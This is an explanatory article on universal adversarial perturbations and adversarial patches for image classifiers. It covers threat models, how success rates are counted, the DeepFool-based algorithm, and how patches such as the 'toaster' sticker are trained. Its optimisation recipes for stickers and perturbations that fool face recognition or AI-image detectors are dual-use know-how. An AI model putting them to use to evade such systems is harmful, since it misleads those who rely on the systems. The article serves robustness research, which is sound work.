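# Universal adversarial patches and how the idea was carried over to graphs and other data

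## What makes an attack universal, and what makes it a patch

A universal adversarial patch is a small piece of content that makes a neural network misclassify most of the inputs that contain it. The best-known example is a printed sticker. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) placed it on a table next to a banana, and an image classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. The attacker computes the patch once, in advance, without needing to know what else will be in the image.

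Attacks on learned classifiers predate the universal patch. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, got deep networks to misclassify photographs by altering them too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered photographs adversarial examples. Each alteration was made for one photograph. In October 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single faint patterns that changed the label of most photographs. That same month, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, presented printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition network mistake the wearer for somebody else. The universal patch followed in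 December 2017.

### A small change with a large effect

Take a classifier $f$ that assigns a label $f(x)$ to an input $x$. An adversarial example is an altered input $x + r$ that satisfies

$$f(x+r) \neq f(x), \qquad \|r\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel, and $r$ is the list of changes to them. The norm $\|r\|_p$ measures the size of the change. With $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any one pixel, and with $p=2$ it is the Euclidean length of $r$. The bound $\varepsilon$, the attacker's budget, is meant to keep the change small enough that the true answer stays the same. Without it, replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a bus would count as a successful attack.

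Szegedy and colleagues fixed a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$, measured by $\|r\|_2$, that gives $f(x+r)=l$ while keeping every pixel in its legal range. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they instead minimised $c|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$ and searched over the weight $c$. The first term penalises large changes, and the second is low when the network outputs $l$.

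Most attacks of this kind use the same calculus that trains the network. Training adjusts each of the network's weights slightly, based on how the loss responds to changes in that weight. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the loss's response to each pixel to adjust the pixels instead.

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The digits became barely readable, but the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 on the same scale reduced accuracy to zero.

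### Two independent choices

An attacker who starts from that single altered photograph has two decisions to make, and neither settles the other.

One is whether to compute the change afresh for every input or once for all of them. A universal perturbation is a single $v$ for which

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta, \qquad \|v\|_p\le\xi ,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images, $\xi$ is the budget, and $\delta$ is the share of images on which the attacker accepts failure. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues let no pixel change by more than 10 on a scale that runs to 255. Once the attacker has $v$, a new photograph costs one addition. A per-input attack has to solve its optimisation problem from scratch each time, with the model at hand.

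The other decision is where the change may go. Both formulas so far allow a change to every pixel and keep each change small. A patch leaves most pixels alone and puts anything at all in the rest:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p .$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside it, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $p$ is the content of the patch, which can take any legal pixel values. The patch is plainly visible, but Brown and colleagues argue that attackers may not care, because many systems run without a human checking each input and a person who notices the patch may take it for art.

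The last of the four combinations is an attack that is confined but not universal. Su and colleagues fooled a classifier on most of a set of 32×32 photographs by changing one pixel in each, chosen separately for each photograph. Brown and colleagues cite this work for contrast.

| | Small change spread over the whole input | Unlimited change confined to a region |
|---|---|---|
| **Computed for each input** | The photographs that Szegedy and colleagues turned into "ostriches" | The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues |
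| **Computed once for all inputs** | The universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | The "toaster" sticker of Brown and colleagues |

The eyeglass frames belong in the right-hand column because they cover only about 6.5% of the face image, but they fall between the two rows. Sharif and colleagues optimised each pair over a set of photographs of one wearer, so the frames work across changes of pose and expression but are made for one face. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, also treats the two properties separately, classing attacks as pixel-level changes or accessories and as individual or universal.

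Usage in the literature is looser than in the table. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), on traffic signs, describes patches as localised perturbations that are "often designed to be universal". Not all patches are universal, and a paper with "patch" in its title may have computed a new one for every image.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can alter

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers, and an attack result means little without one. In Sharif and colleagues' threat model, the attacker arrives after training, cannot tamper with the training data, and controls only her own appearance, but she knows the network's architecture and parameters.

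NIST classes this as an evasion attack, which alters the inputs to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples to change what the model learns. A backdoor attack can use a pattern that looks exactly like an adversarial patch, but the attacker first poisons the training data so that the model learns to react to that pattern, then shows it the pattern after deployment. This requires control of both the training data and the test data, whereas an adversarial patch works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

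An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong output, the target class. For the eyeglass frames, Sharif and colleagues call these dodging and impersonation. The wearer dodges by raising the loss on her own identity and impersonates by lowering the loss on someone else's, which is usually harder. In every photograph, one of their three test wearers dodged a network trained to recognize 143 people, but the same wearer passed for Colin Powell, a randomly chosen target, in only 16%. Success depends a good deal on the pairing of wearer and target, and another wearer passed for the television host Carson Daly every time.

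Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker doesn't know the parameters, but she can query the model and learn from its outputs, which may be full confidence scores or just the final label. Or she can compute the attack on a model of her own and hope that it also works on the real one. NIST recognises grey-box cases too, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. It says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against a worst-case adversary, so a white-box success rate is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what an outsider would achieve.

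### Three meanings of "transfer"

People say that an attack "transfers" in at least three situations, and evidence for one of them isn't evidence for the others.

"Universal" can mean that the attack works on new inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations on 10,000 training images and tested them on 50,000 others. For CaffeNet, one of their six networks, the perturbation changed the label on 93.1% of the training images and 93.3% of the new ones. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed more than 30% of labels on another network, GoogLeNet.

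It can also mean that the attack works on new models, which is how most papers use "transferability". Here the results of the same experiments are much more mixed. The perturbation for GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of labels on GoogLeNet but only 39.2% on another network, VGG-16. The one for VGG-19 changed more than 53% on every network tested. The paper calls such perturbations "doubly universal" with the qualifier "to some extent", which matters because the attack's success varies so much between networks.

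An attack can transfer between models without being universal. Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for one digit classifier on others, and got error rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. None of those examples was universal, since each digit had its own alteration. Some later writing confuses the two properties. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), for example, introduces universal perturbations as a response to the search for attacks that don't depend on the model. Some universal perturbations do have that property, but they are called universal because the same perturbation works on many inputs.

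The third sense is the spread of the idea to new kinds of data. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* that universal perturbations began with image classification and have since moved into other domains. In this sense, the method carries over but the perturbation doesn't. A network that takes graphs as input can't process a block of pixels, so the counterpart of a patch is a small set of nodes and links. Each kind of data also has its own constraints. Words don't vary continuously as pixels do, and an altered sentence should keep its meaning. In network security, NIST cites two papers that tried methods from continuous data and found that these methods produced infeasible examples. A strong result on images is therefore a reason to try the method on other data, but little evidence that it will work there.

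### Why success rates from different papers don't compare

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested inputs on which the attack works. The definition of success and the choice of test inputs vary between papers.

In an invented example, a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly. An attack meant to produce the label "toaster" makes 600 of those 800 wrong. Of the 200 that were already wrong, 80 get a different wrong label, 20 happen to get the correct one, and 100 keep the label they had. After the attack, 300 of the 1,000 photographs are labeled "toaster".

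| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports the target class | All 1,000 | 30% |
| The label differs from the one before the attack | All 1,000 | 70% |
| The label was right before and is wrong after | The 800 correct ones | 75% |
| The label is wrong after the attack | All 1,000 | 78% |

All four rules are in use. Brown and colleagues count hits on the target class. So does *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), which also warns that a rate of 0 implies nothing about accuracy, because the model may have misclassified every sign as something other than the target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count any changed label and call the result the fooling ratio. Their rule needs no true labels, so it also counts the 20 accidental corrections in the example as successes.

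*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) and *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) test only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. This separates the attack's effect from the model's ordinary mistakes, but as the second paper points out, two models can then have different denominators on the same set of images. For targeted attacks, *Immune Defense* (2023) goes further and drops images whose true label is already the target.

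The last row uses the formula from *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which divides by the whole dataset and so counts the model's existing errors as successes for the attack. *SoK* (2024), a survey of how much knowledge attacks assume, objects that success rates can be deceiving because attacks on models that were already poor score higher. It proposes squaring the rate and subtracting the square of the error rate on unaltered inputs. In the example, that gives $0.78^2 - 0.20^2 \approx 0.57$. This correction is sensible, but the resulting score is no longer a proportion.

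A metric's name doesn't show how success is counted. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the term "fooling rate" but counts only images that were classified correctly before the attack. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses the abbreviation SR both for targeted attacks, where the model must output the target label, and for untargeted ones, where any changed label counts. Even under the same rule, results can depend on whether a confidence threshold is added. One person wearing the eyeglass frames was identified as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of photographs when she only had to be the most probable identity, and in 48% when that probability also had to exceed a threshold.

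The figure also depends on the attacker's budget. Cinà and colleagues stress that an attack can do well at one value of $\varepsilon$ and badly at another. For a patch, the area it covers plays the same role as $\varepsilon$. They also found that results depend on the software. On a measure of how close an attack comes to the best known result, two code libraries' versions of the APGD attack scored 90.9% and 26% on CIFAR-10 images.

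## How one perturbation is computed to fool a network on most inputs

Two photographs of different things have little in common pixel by pixel, so it is surprising that one fixed pattern can change the label of most of them. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows how this can happen. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. Adding a perturbation $v$ gives

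$$f(x+v)=f(x)+w\cdot v .$$

The shift $w\cdot v$ doesn't depend on $x$, so every input's score moves by the same amount.

That amount can be large even when $v$ is faint. A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.001, and the attacker may change each value by at most 0.01. She shifts the score most by raising every value with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every value with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds about 0.00001 to the score on average, and together they add about 1.5, which flips every input that scored between −1.5 and 0 to the positive class. If she chose the signs at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be about 0.004.

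The same $v$ is useless against inputs that already had positive scores, because it pushes them further from the boundary. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out that one fixed vector can fool only half of the inputs to a two-class linear classifier if the classes are balanced. More classes would help a single vector fool 80% or 90% of inputs. With 1,000 equally common classes, a push toward one of them is wasted on only the 0.1% of inputs that already belong there.

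### The smallest step across a boundary

The original algorithm for universal perturbations relies on a method for single images called DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced in a paper of that name. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that takes an image across a decision boundary, the set of points where two classes have equal scores. For the linear classifier there is an exact answer, which is to move straight at the boundary along its normal, the direction perpendicular to it:

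$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w .$$

In the example, if every weight has size 0.001, an input that scores −1 needs a change of about 0.0066 to each value.

A deep network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool pretends that the network is linear near the current image, takes the step that would be right if it were, and repeats the calculation from where it lands. With many classes it also has to work out which boundary is nearest. Let $c$ be the image's original label and $f_k$ the network's score for class $k$. For every other class, DeepFool computes the gap in scores, $f'_k=f_k(x)-f_c(x)$, and the direction in which that gap changes fastest, $w'_k=\nabla f_k(x)-\nabla f_c(x)$. It then picks the closest class $l$ and steps toward it:

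$$l=\arg\min_{k\neq c}\frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_2},\qquad r=\frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\,w'_l .$$

DeepFool stops taking steps when the label changes. Because the steps often end exactly on the boundary, it multiplies their sum by 1.02 to cross it. The method is greedy and may miss the smallest change that works, but the changes it finds are tiny. For CaffeNet, a photo classifier, their Euclidean norm averaged 0.27% of the image's.

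### Adding up the steps

A DeepFool perturbation fits one image. To get one that fits most images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues go through a training set and keep a running total:

1. Start with $v=0$.
2. Take the next image $x_i$ and check whether adding $v$ already changes its label. If so, skip it.
3. If not, run DeepFool from $x_i+v$ to find the smallest extra change, $\Delta v_i$, that would change the label.
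4. Add this to the total and bring the result back within the budget: $v\leftarrow \mathcal P_{p,\xi}(v+\Delta v_i)$.
5. After a full pass, stop if $v$ changes the labels of more than a share $1-\delta$ of the training images. Otherwise make another pass.

The projection $\mathcal P_{p,\xi}$ replaces a vector with the nearest one whose $\ell_p$ norm is at most $\xi$. It clips each pixel's change to the range $[-\xi, \xi]$ for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and shrinks any vector longer than $\xi$ to length $\xi$ for the $\ell_2$ norm.

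The loop is not guaranteed to end, because a step that fools one image can return an earlier one to its original class. On the two-class linear classifier, this happens forever. For example, suppose image A has a score of −1 and image B has a score of 0.5. The first step shifts all scores up by just over 1, which flips A and leaves B at about 1.5. The second step shifts them down by about 1.5, which flips B and puts A back on its original side. The same thing happens on the next pass.

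On deep networks with 1,000 classes, the steps accumulate instead of cancelling. The algorithm only has to find a universal perturbation within the budget, not the smallest one, and there are many. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got five perturbations for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training images. The five looked alike in style but were nearly perpendicular as vectors. Later attacks on graphs use the same loop but change links instead of pixels.

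### Results on the networks of the time

The 2016 experiments used six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The perturbation was limited either to 10 per pixel value or to a Euclidean length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. The table gives the fooling ratios that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on new images.

| Network attacked | Limit of 10 per pixel value | Limit of 2,000 on length | Same perturbation on the other five networks (limit of 10) |
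|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 53.6–73.5% |

Transfer rates are highest between closely related networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. A perturbation's success on the network it was computed for doesn't predict its success on others. VGG-F's perturbation had the highest success rate on its own network but changed only 42% of labels on VGG-16. The perturbation for VGG-16 was less successful on its own network but changed at least 55.8% of labels on every network tested.

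The fooled images tended to receive one of several dominant labels. For GoogLeNet, the researchers drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most of them pointed to a single label. Nothing in the algorithm targets these labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guess that they occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points.

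### Shared directions

Random noise needs to be far stronger to have the same effect. On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation changed about 85% of labels at a length of 2,000, while random vectors of that length changed 10%. To change the label of a typical image, random noise would need a length of around 20,000, about 40% of the length of the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reason that if the network's decision boundaries near different photographs faced unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would need to be about that long. A much shorter one works, which suggests that the directions have something in common.

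To test this, they used DeepFool, whose perturbation for an image is approximately the normal to the nearest boundary. They computed these perturbations for many photographs, scaled each to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of a matrix show how its columns spread over a set of perpendicular directions. These values fall off slowly when the columns point in many different directions, but they fell off fast for the normals, which means that a small number of directions account for most of them.

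If those shared directions explain the effect, even a random mixture of them should fool the network on many images. To test this, the researchers took the first 100 directions, out of more than 150,000 dimensions, and drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space they span. It changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images. That is almost four times the rate for ordinary random vectors, so the shared directions explain part of the effect, but it is less than half the rate of the perturbation that the algorithm finds. The paper attributes this gap to the algorithm choosing the best direction in the space, while the test chose one at random.

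The 2017 follow-up offers a better explanation for the gap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first assume that the decision boundaries near natural images are flat. They prove that if the normals to these boundaries lie close to an $m$-dimensional space, there is a universal perturbation $v$ whose length grows with $\sqrt m$, whereas the length of random noise needed to fool the network grows with $\sqrt d$ for an input of $d$ values. (Here $v$ counts as fooling the network on an input if adding either $v$ or $-v$ does so, which avoids the half-and-half limit of the two-class case.) In deep networks, however, $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes, and the guaranteed length becomes too large to explain how small the real perturbations are.

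They then allow the boundary to bend. Picture walking away from an image along some direction. If the boundary curves in toward the image, the walker meets it sooner than she would meet a flat one. When many images share directions along which their boundaries curve inward, a short walk along one of these takes most of them across. The second theorem makes this precise. With curvature of at least $\kappa$ along most directions in a shared $m$-dimensional space, a universal perturbation exists with a length of roughly

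$$\frac{\kappa^{-1}}{\sqrt m}+\kappa^{-1/2},$$

which shrinks as the curvature grows. The proof works by drawing vectors at random from that space, so it also predicts that random vectors from the space will do as universal perturbations.

This prediction held up in an experiment on LeNet, a small network trained on the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10. The researchers used only 100 training images to find the directions of greatest average curvature. Random vectors from the space of those directions changed nearly 85% of labels on new images, and random noise would have to be five times as long to do the same. The original algorithm performed comparably but needed at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the space of shared normals did much worse. The theory may also explain why perturbations transfer between models, since the curved directions of LeNet partly coincide with those of another network,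 NiN. The evidence for large networks is weaker. The paper shows that CaffeNet's boundary curves strongly along the universal perturbation and hardly at all along random directions, but it reports the 85% figure only for LeNet.

### The image as noise

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) propose instead that a universal perturbation contains its own features, which are strong enough to dominate the network's response. On this account the photograph beneath it acts as noise, whereas the perturbation is usually considered the noise.

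Their test uses logits, the raw class scores that a network produces before turning them into probabilities. They ran a photograph, a perturbation and the sum of the two through VGG-19, then computed the Pearson correlation between the logits of the sum and those of each part. This correlation is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. To check that the measure was meaningful, they first tried it on sums of two ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases, that photograph's logits had the higher correlation with the sum's.

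When a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the logits of the sum followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the photograph, though less strongly. With perturbations computed for a single image, the logits still mostly followed those of the photograph, even though the label was wrong. So this account applies specifically to universal perturbations, and single-image ones seem to work by interacting with the image they were made for.

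If training photographs serve only as background noise for the perturbation, the choice of photographs should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations for ImageNet classifiers from three unrelated collections, two of everyday objects and one of places. Averaged over eight target classes, these made GoogLeNet classify between 58.9% and 60.0% of ImageNet photographs as the target class, and perturbations computed from ImageNet's own training images did no better. But plain white images and random noise worked less well as background, which suggests that photographs are more than noise to the perturbation.

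The features are also specific to each network. Most other networks did not respond to the "sea lion" perturbation for ResNet-152 as a sea lion. It sent 70% of images to that class on ResNet-152 and under 2% on VGG-16, although it still misled VGG-16 on 55% of images. The targeted attack transferred better between VGG-16 and VGG-19, at 14% in one direction and 45% in the other.

The experiments don't rule out either account, though Zhang and colleagues present theirs as independent of the shape of decision boundaries. If boundaries have similar shapes around photographs of any kind, the geometric account also predicts that unrelated photographs will work for training, and it better explains why random noise, which lies far from any photograph, fails. The feature account explains dominant labels more naturally. The two may well describe the same thing, one in terms of the input space and the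 other in terms of the output. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues say that research into why universal perturbations exist is still at an early stage.

### Faster methods, and methods without photographs

The original algorithm is slow. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image for GoogLeNet on the graphics card its developers used, so one pass through 10,000 images could take more than two hours. The original algorithm also handles one image at a time and computes each step from that image alone.

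Most later methods update the perturbation directly, as if it were one more set of network weights. Zhang and colleagues take a random batch $B$ of 32 images, average the gradient of a loss over the batch,

$$g=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\nabla_v\,\mathcal L(x+v),$$

and pass $g$ to Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks. They rescale $v$ to the budget after each update and stop after 1,000 updates. For an untargeted attack, the loss is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, with a floor so that images that are already fooled stop counting. With the same limit of 10 per pixel value, this raised the fooling ratio on VGG-16 from 78.3% to 94.3%, and on ResNet-152 from 84.0% to 90.1%. Part of the variation between networks in the 2016 results therefore came from the algorithm, and a lower rate was weak evidence that a network was more robust. The direct method also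 made universal adversarial training affordable, a defence that updates the network and the perturbation together.

Another approach trains a second network, the generator, to produce perturbations. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) feed 100 random numbers into a generator, scale its output to the budget, add the result to images, and use the attacked network's errors to train the generator. Each new set of random numbers yields another perturbation. With the limit on pixel changes, the attacked VGG-19 got 84.6% of ImageNet test images wrong, slightly more than the 82.3% for the original algorithm. Other generators have had mixed results. In the comparison that Zhang and colleagues compiled for their survey, a generator called NAG slightly beats the direct method on GoogLeNet (90.4% to 88.9%) but does much worse on VGG-16 (77.6%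 to 94.3%). The survey lists the need to train a generator as a drawback.

An attacker may have the network but no suitable photographs. Data-free methods look for a perturbation that makes the network's layers respond as strongly as possible, in the hope that overloaded layers pass on little useful information about the image. A common version minimises

$$\mathcal L(v)=-\,\mathbb E_{z}\sum_i\log\|A_i(z+v)\|_2 ,$$

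where $A_i$ is the output of layer $i$ and $z$ is random noise standing in for a photograph. The early results were weak. When Hayes and Danezis tested the first such method, VGG-19 got 41% of images wrong, but its error rate without any attack was already 29%.

Data-free methods have since caught up. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) observe that a network assigns different labels to different regions of a half-finished perturbation. One that the network labelled "safe" as a whole contained regions that it labelled "brain coral", "puck" and "slot", which fits the idea that these patterns carry features. So they add noise to the perturbation, crop random regions, enlarge them, and use the results as training images for the next update. Their perturbation for VGG-16 changed 96.3% of labels on that network. The one for ResNet-152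 changed an average of 78% on four other networks, compared with 69% for a recent method that used the real training images. On ResNet-152 itself, it changed 86%, compared with 94% for that method, perhaps because using the real images leads to a closer fit to the one network.

### Newer networks

Most of these figures come from decade-old convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Lee and colleagues also tried two networks from 2022. Their method changed 86.6% of labels on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. The other network, DeiT3, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles and computes how they relate to each other. The method changed 9.5% of its labels, even with full access to the model. Oddly, the perturbation computed on DeiT3 changed far more labels on the old convolutional networks, 43% on average.

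Lee and colleagues suggest that this happens either because their method, like the one they compared it with, was designed for convolutional networks, or because universal perturbations in general transfer poorly to transformers. The first explanation looks more plausible for the white-box failure, because other work has found universal perturbations that do affect transformers. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) presents a single perturbation that transfers across several transformers trained on images of tissue. Its loss ignores class labels and pushes the network's internal representation of each perturbed image away from that of the original. The perturbation often has a visible grid that lines up with the edges of the transformer's tiles. These models are all transformers, though, so the result doesn't show that a perturbation can transfer between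 convolutional networks and transformers.

Recent work has also applied universal perturbations to models that handle images and text together. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes transfer between such models as still limited in some situations, particularly when the budget is small. *LAMP* (2026) learns universal perturbations against models that answer questions about several images at once. Its success rate was still about 70% against each of two defences.

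*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) tested a universal perturbation, confined to a band of the picture, on a detector of AI-generated images. This single perturbation made the detector classify about 35% of fakes as real, fewer than when the attacker computed a new perturbation for each image. The detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, was still 0.923. A stricter threshold might therefore catch many of the fakes that got through, though with more false alarms.

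## How an adversarial patch is trained and why it overrides the rest of the image

A universal perturbation changes every pixel and has to line up exactly with the photograph. A printed sticker can't meet either condition, because the attacker can't alter the rest of the scene and doesn't know the camera's distance or angle, or where in the frame the sticker will appear. Brown and colleagues therefore trained the patch to work on average over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles.

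### The training objective

They define an application operator, $A(p,x,l,t)$, which takes a patch $p$, an image $x$, a location $l$ and a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size. The operator transforms the patch and then pastes it over the image at that location, so the mask turns, moves and changes size along with the patch. The attacker looks for the patch that gives the highest value of

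$$J(p)=\mathbb E_{x,l,t}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

Here $\hat y$ is the target class, and the symbol $\mathbb E$ stands for the average over random draws of a training image, a location and a transformation. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so each training step estimates it from a few draws:

1. Pick some photographs at random, and for each one a random location, angle and size.
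2. Paste the current patch into each photograph accordingly.
3. Run the results through the network and note the probability of "toaster" for each.
4. Work out how the average logarithm of those probabilities responds to each pixel of the patch.
5. Adjust the patch's pixels slightly in the direction that raises the average, then start again with new draws.

The photographs and the network's weights stay fixed. Step 4 has to trace the response back through the rotation and resizing, which is easy because each pixel of the transformed patch is a weighted sum of a few pixels of the original patch.

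Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of "toaster" from 0.1% to 1% on one photograph adds as much to the objective as raising it from 10% to 100% on another. The training therefore strongly favors changes that make the patch work on the photographs and placements where it still fails.

Training the patch on random photographs makes it universal. A pattern that works only next to a banana does little to improve the training objective, because most of the photographs don't contain one.

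### Averaging over transformations

The idea of averaging over random transformations comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), who call it expectation over transformation. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a slight change of angle or lighting. Athalye and colleagues therefore optimised what the classifier receives after the change. If the attacker controls $x'$ and the classifier receives $t(x')$, the objective is

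$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb E_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))-\lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the target class, $d$ measures the visible difference in colour from the original $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack.

They tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class, and tested each altered photograph under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shift, brightness and noise. On average, the Inception v3 classifier assigned the target class in 96.4% of these tests.

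The transformation $t$ can also render a solid object from a random viewpoint under random lighting, in which case $x'$ is the colour pattern on the object's surface. With ten digital objects and 20 targets for each, the average success rate was 83.4%, though it varied widely. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle whose colours they had optimised to be classified as "rifle". The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

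The wider the range of conditions an adversarial image has to tolerate, the more the image has to be changed. Athalye and colleagues report that an image that only has to tolerate rotations of up to 30° needs a smaller change than one that has to tolerate rotation, shifts and rescaling.

The turtle's colours don't work on any other object. Brown and colleagues made the attack universal by also averaging over photographs, and they no longer required the result to resemble an original.

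An attacker who wants to disguise the patch can restore a weaker version of that requirement. The mask lets the patch take any shape, and a constraint $\|p-p_{\text{orig}}\|_\infty<\epsilon$ keeps every pixel value close to that of a chosen starting image. The paper's own disguised patches used a slightly different method. They were cut to the shape of a peace sign, and training penalised their Euclidean distance from a tie-dye pattern. They kept much of their power to fool the classifier.

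### The toaster experiments

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They trained one kind of patch on a single network and tested it on the same network. They trained an ensemble patch on all five and averaged its success over them. For the black-box test, they trained a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. For every patch size, they pasted the patch at random locations into 400 random test images and counted how often the network classified the image as the target class.

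An ordinary photograph of a toaster, pasted in as a control, did far worse than the trained patches. This suggests that the patches don't work only because they put a toaster in the picture.

The sticker that made VGG-16 classify a banana as a toaster was trained on the ensemble, which included VGG-16, so this was a white-box attack. Brown and colleagues advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. They support the claim that the patch still works after being printed with this demonstration and a video, but they don't give a success rate over many photographs.

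They also tested the printed patch on a third-party phone app, Demitasse, and it fooled the app only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggest this might be because they hadn't adjusted the patch to the colours a printer can reproduce, as Sharif and colleagues did for their eyeglass frames. But a printed patch of modest size worked on VGG-16, so the app's unfamiliar model probably mattered too.

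### A smaller patch with fewer demands

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) got similar results with much smaller patches. They placed 42×42-pixel patches, about 2% of the area of a 299×299 image, near the corners to avoid covering the main object. By their reading of the 2017 results, the earlier white-box patches had to cover about 10% of the image to work in 90% of cases.

Their loss is a little different. It uses logits, the raw class scores, and maximises

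$$M(y_{\text{target}}\mid x')-M(y_{\text{source}}\mid x'),$$

where $M$ gives the logit of a class, $x'$ is the image with the patch in it, and $y_{\text{source}}$ is the original label. Each step thus pushes the target class up and the original class down. In practice they push down whichever class currently has the highest score.

The initial experiments used patches made for one image and one location. The model ranked the target class first in 91% of trials, but moving a patch by a single pixel was enough to restore the original label with high confidence, because the pattern depended on its exact alignment with the surrounding pixels. This shows that much of a universal patch's robustness comes from the random draws in training.

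Karmon and colleagues then picked a random location and one of 100 training images at every step. They made patches for 14 target classes and tested each in the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

| Result on new images | Any pixel values | Legal pixel values only |
|---|---|---|
| Target class most probable | 89% | 74.1% |
| Target class at 90% probability or more | 43% | 28.3% |
| Original label lost | 100% | 78.9% |

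The left-hand column is for patches whose pixel values are allowed to fall outside the range of a real image, so no printer or image file could reproduce them. Karmon and colleagues compare such a patch to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye.

The patches in *LaVAN* are smaller because they have to meet fewer requirements. They don't have to survive printing, rotation or rescaling, and each one attacks only the network it was trained on. Those in the left-hand column don't have to be valid images. Each patch still has to work on many images and at many locations. Karmon and colleagues say they wanted to study the blind spots of classifiers and weren't attempting a physical attack.

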